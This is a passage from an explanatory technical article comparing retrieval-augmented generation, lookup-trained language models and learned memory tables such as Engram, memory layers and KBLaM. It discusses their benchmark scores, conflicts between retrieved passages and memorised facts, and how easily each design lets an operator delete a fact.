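Suppose the model gives "15" a probability of 0.05 after "Napoleon was born on August", while the neighbours give it 0.80. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, the mixture gives it 0.24, almost five times the model's probability. The model's prediction still has three-quarters of the weight, so a wrong date can remain the most probable if the model gives it a high probability.

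SILO (2023) limits legal risk by keeping some text out of training. The model is trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and it searches a separate store of copyrighted books and news while writing. If a publisher withdraws a book, the operator can delete it from the store without changing the weights, which were never trained on it. This separates text more cleanly than masking does, but it works on whole documents. Napoleon's birthday can still end up in the weights if a public-domain book mentions it, and the model learns no grammar or style from the books kept out of training. Offloading separates facts from the rest of each sentence, so the model can learn the language of a text without learning its facts.

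Self-RAG (2023) fine-tunes an already trained model to decide for itself when to search. The model writes markers that request passages and grade whether those passages support its answer. The facts it memorised earlier remain in its weights. The same is true of SPLM, a 2025 system that Feldman and colleagues describe, which keeps its external memory small by storing only facts the trained model doesn't already know.

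### Searching while reasoning

Models that reason at length before answering can now search while they reason. The model writes a query partway through its reasoning, and the software runs the search and inserts the documents it finds. The model then continues reasoning and can search again. Search-o1 and R1-Searcher are research systems that do this, and commercial assistants with web search work in broadly the same way.

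A model that searches as it writes resembles the relational LMLM, which also pauses mid-text while software answers its request. But the search-using model receives whole documents and has to find the fact in them. It also learned facts into its weights during training, so it can skip the search and answer from memory. That flexibility is useful to an operator who wants correct answers, but it also means the model may still state a fact after the operator has deleted it from the documents.

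Giving a model more documents doesn't always help. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026), Wu, Sachan and colleagues gave models hard problems along with passages from a web-scale collection. Models trained to follow instructions improved modestly, while reasoning models often gained little or got worse. Wu and colleagues argue that solving hard problems in mathematics, science and coding depends less on having more facts than on knowing what to try next.

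Researchers built a store of 32 million short procedures, indexed by the kind of subproblem each one solves. With 30 attempts per problem, retrieving procedures raised accuracy by 19.5 percent over no retrieval. Part of that gain came from choosing among more attempts. The gain was 8.9 percent over models with the same number of attempts but no procedures. A procedure averages about 200 tokens and has no single correct value, so it would not fit in a database of triples or short spans.

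### The designs side by side

The RAG column describes the simple version in the Cornell tests.

| | RAG | Search while reasoning | Relational LMLM | Co-LMLM | KARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What training puts in the weights | Language and any facts the model can memorise | Language, facts and how to search | Language, common knowledge and how to query | Language, common knowledge, very famous facts and how to query | Language and facts from earlier training, then how to query |
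| Who starts a search, and when | Software, once, before the answer | The model, during its reasoning | The model, just before a fact | The model, just before a fact | The model, just before a fact |
| Form of the query | The words of the prompt | A written search query | An entity and a relation | A vector from the hidden state | A relation token and a name |
| What comes back | Four 100-word passages | Documents or web pages | One value | One span of source text | One value and a description |
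| Added input | About 530 tokens | Grows with every search | A query and a value per fact | Two markers and a span per fact | A query, a value and a description per fact |
| When nothing matches | Irrelevant passages, with no warning | The model searches again or answers from memory | "Unknown", or ordinary writing on T-REx | Ordinary writing from the weights | A failure marker, then the weights |
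| What deletion achieves | The passage goes, but the memory stays | The document goes, but the memory stays | The entry goes, and the weights hold less of the fact | The same, once every copy is gone | The entry goes, but the memory stays |

Irrelevant passages can do more harm than an empty result. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which models answered a question correctly from memory and then saw it again with added text. The models dropped their original answer in more than 60 percent of cases, whether or not the text was relevant. The lookup systems can discard a poor match because each search returns a similarity score or a definite failure. RAG systems can also use a cut-off, but the Cornell version has none.

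### When a passage contradicts the model's memory

Suppose a retrieved passage gives Napoleon's birthday as August 16. Copying from the passage makes "16" more likely, while the model's weights, trained on many texts with the correct date, make "15" more likely. Both affect the same prediction, and the model writes whichever token ends up with the higher probability. Ordinary training doesn't teach the model that the passage should override its weights, because an earlier statement in ordinary text may be wrong or about someone else.

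There is no simple way to stop a model from using facts stored in its weights. Researchers have found parts of models that mostly copy from the prompt and others that mostly recall facts. But *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) cites earlier work in which these parts swapped roles after a slight change in the conflict between prompt and memory. In the paper's own tests, a model's preference for the prompt's answer or the remembered one became clear only in the second half of its layers.

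Researchers tested 31 open models with prompts that state, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. On average, the models gave the real capital 30 percent of the time. The figure was 58 percent for official languages and 7 percent for company headquarters. A model can score low because it never learned the facts, rather than because it favors the prompt over its memory. The smaller models had learned none of the book authors in the test, so they had no stored answer to give in place of the false one.

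Larger models kept to their memorised answers more often. Other influences were less consistent. Models did so more often for more famous countries in 17 of the 31 cases, but not in Qwen3-32B, the largest. Training to follow instructions reduced reliance on memory by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 models, but increased it by 20.9 points in Ministral-3 models. Rewording the question changed Qwen3-14B's share of memorised answers by up to 95 points (the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80 for such changes), so a single figure for a model's reliance on memory means little without the exact prompt.

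Jeripity Venkata tested five stronger models on 450 PopQA questions. When a false sentence came just before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. These figures fell to 85.1 and 84.0 percent in another version, where the model answered from memory before it was shown the false sentence as a new source. In that version, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false answer more often for less famous subjects, at 84.6 percent for the least-viewed third and 53.8 percent for the most-viewed third.

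Differences in wording explain some older disagreements about how often models follow a passage that contradicts them. According to Jeripity Venkata, Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models ignored such a passage about 47 percent of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed one about 96 percent of the time. Longpre's team had replaced a name in an existing passage, so the rest of the text still fitted the old answer. Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the new answer. Fouilhé and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, since a fluent supporting passage made the false answer more likely in all 31 models.

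Facts that change over time may be harder to override with a retrieved passage. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's changeability predicted a model's resistance to a contradicting passage better than the fact's popularity did. In Jeripity Venkata's PopQA sample, popularity mattered but the number of edits to an entity's Wikidata page did not. He attributes this to PopQA's stable facts, such as who directed a film. If changeable facts are harder to override, RAG is least reliable for the facts that most need updating.

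When a strong model is given one clear passage, its tendency to answer from memory instead now looks like a minor problem. Such models are more likely to accept a false passage than to reject a true one. The failures that Crespin and colleagues found with Bulgaria's altered facts came from a 4-billion-parameter model without instruction training. Asked what the people of Bulgaria are called, it ignored the Slovak name in its prompt and answered "Bulgarians". Results like this probably overstate how much offloading would help a strong model when facts change.

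Tests of conflict between the prompt and a memorised fact don't cover deletion, because once a passage is deleted, nothing in the prompt contradicts the fact. An operator could instruct the model not to mention the fact, but every prompt would then have to include the fact or a description of it.

Lookup training reduces conflict in two ways. Masking leaves fewer competing facts in the weights, and the model learns from the training text to use the looked-up value in the sentence. KARLA still has all its old memorized facts, yet it followed the altered database more reliably than RAG did, so training on the lookup format may be enough to resolve conflicts without removing facts from the weights. If so, fine-tuning a RAG model on passages that contradict its memory might help in the same way.

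### The Cornell comparisons

Zhao and colleagues added RAG to OpenAI's original GPT-2 and compared it with a relational LMLM of the same design and size (355 million parameters).

| Model | FactScore | PopQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-2 with RAG | 20.1 | 37.5 | 75.8 |
| Relational LMLM | 23.9 | 52.0 | 58.7 |

The lookup model leads by 14.5 points on PopQA and trails by 17.1 on T-REx. Its lead of 3.8 points on FactScore comes from only 100 biographies, so it is weak evidence.

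Feldman and colleagues ran a better-controlled test by training a standard model and Co-LMLM, each with 360 million parameters, on the same web text and Wikipedia articles. The table also includes SmolLM2, which was trained on far more text, and two variants of Co-LMLM.

| Model, 360 million parameters | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
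| Standard with RAG | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| SmolLM2 with RAG | 52.2 | 36.9 | 17.9 | 86.7 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM, forced lookup | 43.3 | 53.3 | 27.6 | 59.3 |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

Co-LMLM beats the standard model with RAG by 16.7 points on PopQA and 6.4 on SimpleQA Verified, but loses by 5.6 on TriviaQA and 31.9 on T-REx. PopQA is probably hard for keyword search because many of the titles in its questions are ordinary words. For "Who is the author of Rage?", BM25 can return many passages about anger. Co-LMLM's query can also reflect that the question asks about an author.

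Part of RAG's advantage on TriviaQA comes from searching for every question, while Co-LMLM searches only if it starts a lookup. With a forced lookup, Co-LMLM scores 43.3 on TriviaQA, which is within the margin of error of the standard model's 42.5. SmolLM2 with RAG still scores almost nine points higher than Co-LMLM with a forced lookup, so on general knowledge, training on more text and retrieving a few passages works better than using a database of spans.

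T-REx is a poor test of either design because its statements come from Wikipedia, which the RAG software searches. Given "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", BM25 can use the rare name and the year to find the sentence that contains the missing word. Real users seldom type the first half of a sentence from the document they need. All three models with RAG score between 86.4 and 86.7, which suggests that the result depends on the search and not on what the model has learned.

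### How fair are these tests?

Apart from T-REx, most of the choices in these tests favour the lookup models:

- The RAG models had no training in reading passages, while the lookup models had practised using lookup results throughout their training. GPT-2's answer about Kang Ji-hwan shows how badly a small untrained model can do with good evidence.
- RAG used keyword search, while Co-LMLM's search vectors come from training on this very task.
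- In Feldman and colleagues' test, RAG searched a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. The Cornell databases come from a later copy, since the relational LMLM's database has an entry on the 2022 World Cup.
- Zhao and colleagues added RAG to OpenAI's GPT-2, not to the standard model that they had trained on Wikipedia. Without RAG, that standard model already scored 44.9 on T-REx, compared with GPT-2's 28.4.

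Zhao and colleagues expect RAG to do better on biographies with larger models trained to follow instructions. A fair comparison for Co-LMLM would be a system that combines a trained search, an up-to-date Wikipedia and a model fine-tuned to answer from passages. Neither Cornell paper tests such a system. It would very likely score higher than those in the table, and the 16.7-point gap on PopQA might shrink considerably. The results so far show that a lookup model beats basic RAG on obscure facts when both use a very small model.

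### KARLA against graph RAG

Crespin and colleagues also compared KARLA with graph RAG on the unaltered database. As in the Bulgaria test, graph RAG's prompt includes every fact stored about an entity, each as a short line such as "Giuseppe Tornatore was born in: Bagheria". Since both systems use YAGO and the same software to identify entities, the quality of the database can't explain the difference between them.

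| Qwen3 size | PopQA, KARLA | PopQA, KARLA without descriptions | PopQA, graph RAG | FactScore, KARLA | FactScore, graph RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 78.6 | 56.0 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 79.0 | 65.8 | 55.0 | 53.7 | 55.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.9 | 67.0 | 56.2 | 58.9 | 56.8 |
| 8 billion | 80.6 | 66.4 | 58.7 | 57.3 | 58.2 |

KARLA beats graph RAG by 22 to 25 points on PopQA, but much of that lead comes from short entity descriptions in KARLA's prompt that the graph RAG prompt lacks. Without them, the lead falls to between 1.5 and 10.8 points. The paper doesn't report the fairer test of giving graph RAG the same descriptions. KARLA was also fine-tuned for its task, while graph RAG used the original Qwen3 models.

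The paper says that KARLA beats graph RAG on FactScore, but in its table graph RAG scores slightly higher at three of the four sizes. With 100 biographies, these differences are too small to show which is better. The paper also says that KARLA without descriptions is only slightly behind graph RAG on this test, but the gap is 18 to 29 points.

KARLA makes more claims per biography than graph RAG, about 40 compared with about 31. Multiplying claims by FactScore gives a rough count of 21 to 24 supported claims for KARLA and 17 to 19 for graph RAG. KARLA also makes more unsupported claims, roughly 17 to 20 compared with 13 to 15. So KARLA writes fuller biographies with about the same proportion of unsupported claims, which is better if the reader minds missing facts more than wrong ones.

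### Which tasks suit each design

RAG is better than a database of short facts for questions that need more than a name or a date, because a retrieved passage can explain why a war began or set out the conditions in a contract. RAG also requires no special training, so an organisation can add it to the strongest model available. The Cornell models trained from scratch with lookups are far smaller. For somebody who only wants accurate answers today, a strong model that can search is the better choice.

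Lookup models suit long texts that mention many small facts about obscure people and places. RAG searches only once, before the model starts writing, so that search has to cover every fact the text will need, while a lookup model can retrieve each fact when it reaches it. Lookup models also suit an operator who must trace a fact to one entry, or who needs to keep as much knowledge as possible out of the model's weights. For example, a restaurant chain might not want its customer service agent to discuss prescription medicine. Removing medical documents from a RAG index wouldn't stop the model from answering from memory.

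The two methods can also work together. RAG raised Co-LMLM's score by 11.9 points on TriviaQA and 6.1 on SimpleQA Verified, but by only 1.2 on PopQA, which is within the margin of error. With the same passages, Co-LMLM beat the standard model by 6.3 points on TriviaQA, 17.9 on PopQA and 12.5 on SimpleQA Verified. These scores don't show how often the model took its answer from a passage rather than a lookup. On SimpleQA Verified, a forced lookup alone did just as well as RAG, so some of RAG's benefit may come from providing facts when the model failed to start a lookup.

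Zhao and colleagues suggest using passages for context and lookups for exact facts about the entities in those passages. An operator would then have to maintain two stores. If the operator corrects Napoleon's birthday in the database but leaves the old date in a passage, both dates appear in the model's input and it may write either one. Deleting a fact would mean finding it in every document as well as in the database, because a model that has learned to copy from passages could still reproduce it.

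## Lookup memories that hold learned vectors instead of readable facts

RAG and the lookup models fetch text that a person can read. Researchers also use "memory" and "lookup" for designs that store vectors, which people can't read. In some of these designs, training sets the vectors, so the table is a part of the weights that the model uses selectively. In others, a model computes the vectors from text.

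A trained table doesn't offload facts the way the Cornell systems do, because the model learns with the ordinary loss. If Napoleon's birthday ends up in the table, training has only moved it from one set of weights to another.

### How Engram finds an entry

Engram, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University, is a table of vectors for short phrases. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary models waste computation on recognising fixed phrases. A model processes text in a sequence of layers. Earlier research traced how one model built up the meaning of "Diana, Princess of Wales" across them. After two layers, the model's internal state at "Wales" represented only a country in the United Kingdom. It represented a royal title by the fourth layer, and Diana only at the sixth.

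Engram replaces some of this work with a lookup at every token:

1. Software converts each token to a standard form, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 percent.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three. At the end of "Princess of Wales", these are "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
3. A hash function, a fixed formula that always gives the same result for the same input, turns each phrase into a row number.
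4. The software repeats this with eight formulas for each phrase length, each with its own table, and joins the 16 vectors it finds.
5. A gate compares the result with the model's hidden state and decides how much of it to use.
6. The model adds this amount to its hidden state and continues its computation.

The hash functions are necessary because there are about 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases, too many for each to have its own row. Unrelated phrases therefore sometimes share a row. But two phrases that share a row under one hash function rarely share one under the other seven, so their combined vectors still differ.

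The gate is a number between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar{h}_t \cdot \bar{k}_t}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{h}_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$, $\bar{k}_t$ is a vector computed from the table entries (both scaled to a standard size), and $d$ is how many numbers each contains. The function $\sigma$ turns a score of 2 into 0.88 and a score of −2 into 0.12. An entry that doesn't fit the context, perhaps because another phrase shares its row, gets a low score and so has little effect. In the published examples, the gate's value is highest at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and stock phrases like "By the way".

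Engram looks up vectors using only the last three tokens, which makes it very different from a fact lookup. After "Napoleon was born on", the last three words are "was born on", so the table returns the same vector whoever the sentence is about. The table can supply information about Napoleon only where his name appears, and the rest of the model has to carry that information forward to the date. The relational LMLM writes his name into the query, so its lookup doesn't depend on how far back the name appeared.

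### What Engram gained at equal cost

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which contains many small networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Their MoE model had 72 experts. For the Engram model, they cut this to 55 and used the freed parameters for a lookup table with 5.7 billion parameters. Both models have 26.7 billion parameters in total, use 3.8 billion of them per token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. A larger version of Engram has an 18.5-billion-parameter table and needs no more computation.

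| Test | MoE, 26.7 billion | Engram, 26.7 billion | Engram, 39.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

(The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but its table shows 3.0. The gain of 3.4 is on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test.)

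Surprisingly for a memory, Engram's largest gain in the table is in reasoning, and its score on PopQA, a test of obscure facts, hardly changes. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to Engram freeing layers for other work. The internal states at the fifth layer of the Engram model most resemble those at about the twelfth layer of the MoE model, so the Engram model seems to recognise names and phrases much sooner. Engram also improved the retrieval of several items hidden in a long text, from 84.2 to 97.0 percent. A readable database is far more effective for obscure facts. Co-LMLM's database raised the PopQA score by about 30 points, although in a much smaller model.

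Cheng and colleagues got the lowest loss when they gave the table 20 to 25 percent of the spare parameters, meaning those a given token doesn't use, and gave the rest to experts. When the table got about 60 percent, the model did no better than one without a table.

They also switched the table off in the finished model. Scores fell to between 29 and 44 percent of their original values on factual tests, and to between 81 and 93 percent on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's facts. The experiment can't establish this, because the model had never worked without its table. If it can no longer recognise a name, it may fail to recall facts stored elsewhere in its weights. The small gains on TriviaQA and PopQA also suggest that the MoE model had stored most of the same facts without a table.

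Engram's clearest practical advantage is speed. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so software can fetch the rows from ordinary computer memory while the graphics processor is still computing the first layer. A table of 100 billion parameters slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by only 2.8 percent. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) suggests moving such tables into a shared pool of memory to reduce hardware costs. Co-LMLM can't fetch its facts in advance because it must first compute the hidden state it uses as a query.

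### Two other trained memories

Apple's version fetches weights by topic. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 clusters, split each into 16 smaller ones, and kept splitting until the lowest level had 65,536. Each cluster has its own block of parameters. For each question, software finds the closest cluster at each level and attaches the matching blocks to a small main model. During training, a block changes only when the model reads a document from its cluster, so unrelated text is less likely to overwrite a rare fact.

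A model with 160 million parameters scored 40.3 percent on tests of specific knowledge when it also used blocks totaling 18 million parameters, fetched from a bank of 4.6 billion. The original model, which had trained for half as long, scored 34.1. With a general-purpose block of the same size in place of the fetched blocks, the model scored 35.7, so choosing blocks by topic accounts for 4.6 points of the gain. The effect was much larger for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. A 1.4-billion-parameter model improved from 17 to 83 percent on the fifth of the elements that appear least often in the training text.

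Memory layers, which Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) at Meta describe in *Memory Layers at Scale*, choose entries by meaning instead of by exact words or topic. The table consists of pairs of vectors, a key and a value, and training sets both. At each token, the model turns its hidden state into a query $q$, finds the few keys most similar to it, and mixes their values:

$$y = \text{softmax}(K_I\, q)\, V_I$$

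Here $K_I$ and $V_I$ are the selected keys and values, and softmax turns the similarities into shares that sum to 1. Comparing a query with a million keys at every token would be slow, so the researchers build each key from two halves, a shortcut from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019). With 1,024 versions of each half, there are about a million possible keys, but the model compares its query with only 2,048 half-keys.

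Adding a table of 64 million entries to a 1.3-billion-parameter model raised its TriviaQA score from 32.6 to 62.1. Llama 2 7B, which took ten times as much computation to train, scored 64.0. But the table brought the model's total to 139 billion parameters, so it needed far more storage than Llama 2 7B. In a comparison at about 3.5 billion total parameters, a model with memory layers scored 42.9 and a mixture-of-experts model scored 31.5. The mixture-of-experts model was probably a weak baseline, because it scored lower than the 1.3-billion-parameter model did without the table.

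### Memories computed from text

Memory³ and KBLaM fall between trained tables and readable databases, because each of their vectors comes from a known piece of text. Both rely on attention, which lets a model use information from earlier tokens. The model computes a key and a value for every token. It then compares each later token's query with the earlier keys and draws most on the values whose keys match best. A model can therefore use stored keys and values as if the source text were in its prompt.

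Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Memory³*, ran their model over 110 million passages of up to 128 tokens and saved some of the key and value vectors it computed. As the model writes, software searches for five relevant passages every 64 tokens and loads their saved vectors. This is like RAG, except that the model has read the passages in advance. The 2.4-billion-parameter model outperformed larger models and RAG systems, and it wrote faster than the RAG systems, although Yang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

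They also estimated which form of storage needs the least computation overall. Training a fact into the weights takes a lot of computation but using it afterwards takes little, while the reverse is true for plain text. For their model, stored vectors need the least computation if it will use a piece of knowledge between about 0.5 and 13,400 times in its lifetime. Plain text is better for knowledge used less often than that, and weights are better for knowledge used more often.

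*KBLaM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) converts each fact triple into one key and one value for every attention layer. For Napoleon's birthday, the key would come from "The birth date of Napoleon" and the value from "August 15, 1769". A ready-made embedding model produces the vectors, and a small trained component translates them into a form that Llama 3 8B can use. Llama's attention covers all the triples at once, so there is no separate search.

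This worked with more than 10,000 triples on one graphics processor. The same processor ran out of memory at about 200 triples when they were included in the prompt as text. The attention weights also show which triples the model drew on. On invented facts like those in its training, KBLaM answered about as well as a model with the triples in its prompt, but it did worse on facts from real company emails. Wang and colleagues warn that a fixed-length vector may not preserve exact names and numbers, which is a serious weakness for this purpose because the Cornell databases hold mostly names and dates.

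### Comparison with a readable database

The table compares these designs with Co-LMLM's database. The last column gives the largest store that each team reports.

| Design | Can a person read an entry? | Can an operator change or delete one fact? | Does new knowledge need training? | Largest store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-LMLM | Yes, with its source document | Yes, after finding every copy | No | 2.2 billion entries |
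| KBLaM | Only the triple behind it | Yes, by replacing one pair of vectors | No | Over 10,000 triples |
| Memory³ | Only the passage behind it | Only by re-encoding or removing a passage | No | 110 million passages |
| Hierarchical memories | No | No, only a whole block | Yes, though the main model can stay fixed | 21 billion parameters |
| Memory layers | No | No demonstrated method | Yes | 128 billion parameters |
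| Engram | No | No demonstrated method | Yes | 18.5 billion parameters trained, 100 billion in a speed test |

KBLaM comes closest to a readable database because its triples don't depend on one another. But like KARLA, it keeps the original model's memorised facts, so deleting a triple may not remove the fact. The test used invented facts, so it can't show whether an edited triple would override a memorised one.

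Deletion from the trained tables is much cruder. When Pouransari and colleagues blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the bank, a model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70 to 20 percent. They see this as a possible basis for privacy controls. But the most specific blocks in that model cover about 780,000 documents each, so removing one to erase a single person would also remove much of what the model knows about related subjects. In Engram, a phrase draws on 16 rows in each of two layers, and other phrases share those rows, so changing them could affect unrelated text. The removable "sink neurons" of MemSinks have a similar limitation.

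Adding knowledge is also harder. A readable database can store a fact after a single mention, but a table of learned vectors has to be trained on it, usually many times. Pouransari and colleagues reduce this problem by protecting rare facts from unrelated updates, but their model still has to train on those facts.

Trained tables have an advantage in size. Pouransari and colleagues criticise external stores, including the relational LMLM's, for compressing text poorly. Their training documents would take up 70 terabytes as a searchable collection, compared with 9 gigabytes for the smallest model's memory bank. But the bank can't preserve most of the detail in those documents, and the criticism applies better to RETRO's chunks of text than to a database of short values.

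Vectors computed from text can take up far more space than the text itself. Memory³'s published settings imply about 450 kilobytes per passage at 16 bits per number, or 50 terabytes for the whole collection. Compression reduces this to a little over 4 terabytes, while the passages themselves would fit in about 60 gigabytes. KBLaM is limited instead by its attention, which has to process every triple. *AtlasKV* (2025) describes a similar method whose resource needs grow roughly with the cube root of the number of triples, which makes databases of around a billion triples feasible.

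### When a lookup memory helps

Engram consults its table at every token, and its gate is supposed to suppress unhelpful entries. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, found that the gate doesn't always succeed. They added Engram-style memory to two already trained Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on biology procedures and chemistry problems. On chemistry problems where the original model had reasoned incorrectly, memory raised scores by 4.71 points. When the original model's answers varied between attempts, memory lowered chemistry scores by up to 4.45 points but raised biology scores by about 2.

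Bi and colleagues then wrote rules that decide from the question whether to use the memory, and these rules did better than turning it on equally often at random. In the worst case, on questions about laboratory protocols, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 60 to 39 percent with memory and fine-tuning combined. With the rules, it was 61 percent. The researchers tuned the rules separately for each task and model, so the rules may not work for other tasks or models. These results don't contradict DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek's model had Engram from the start, while the Qwen models had learned to work without a memory.

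*Mixture-of-Memories*, by Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), combines trained memories with a readable store. The base model's weights stay fixed. Two trained memories adjust its predictions, and a small router sets how much each one contributes at each token. The readable store holds questions and their answers as text. For each new question, the system finds the closest stored question, and a gate estimates whether its answer is correct. If the gate accepts the answer, the system copies it word for word.

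The store works much better with its own gate than under the router's control, raising scores on three question-answering tests by 7.87 to 8.86 points instead of 0.75 to 1.23. The router had trained while the store was empty or nearly empty, and had learned not to use it. Part of the larger gain may come from test questions that closely resemble the store's contents, which were question-and-answer pairs from the tests' own training sets.

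After Lu and colleagues added 200 facts that a model had got wrong, it immediately answered 99.5 to 100 percent of those questions correctly. The questions used the exact stored wording, so this shows that the system can return an entry, not that it can recognise a rephrased question. Among 400 other questions that the models had answered correctly, one answer changed. The release year of *Call Me by Your Name* went from the correct 2017 to "May 11, 2018" because the gate accepted an entry about something else. Lu and colleagues expect more such errors as the store grows, and recommend it for targeted corrections rather than for very large collections of facts.
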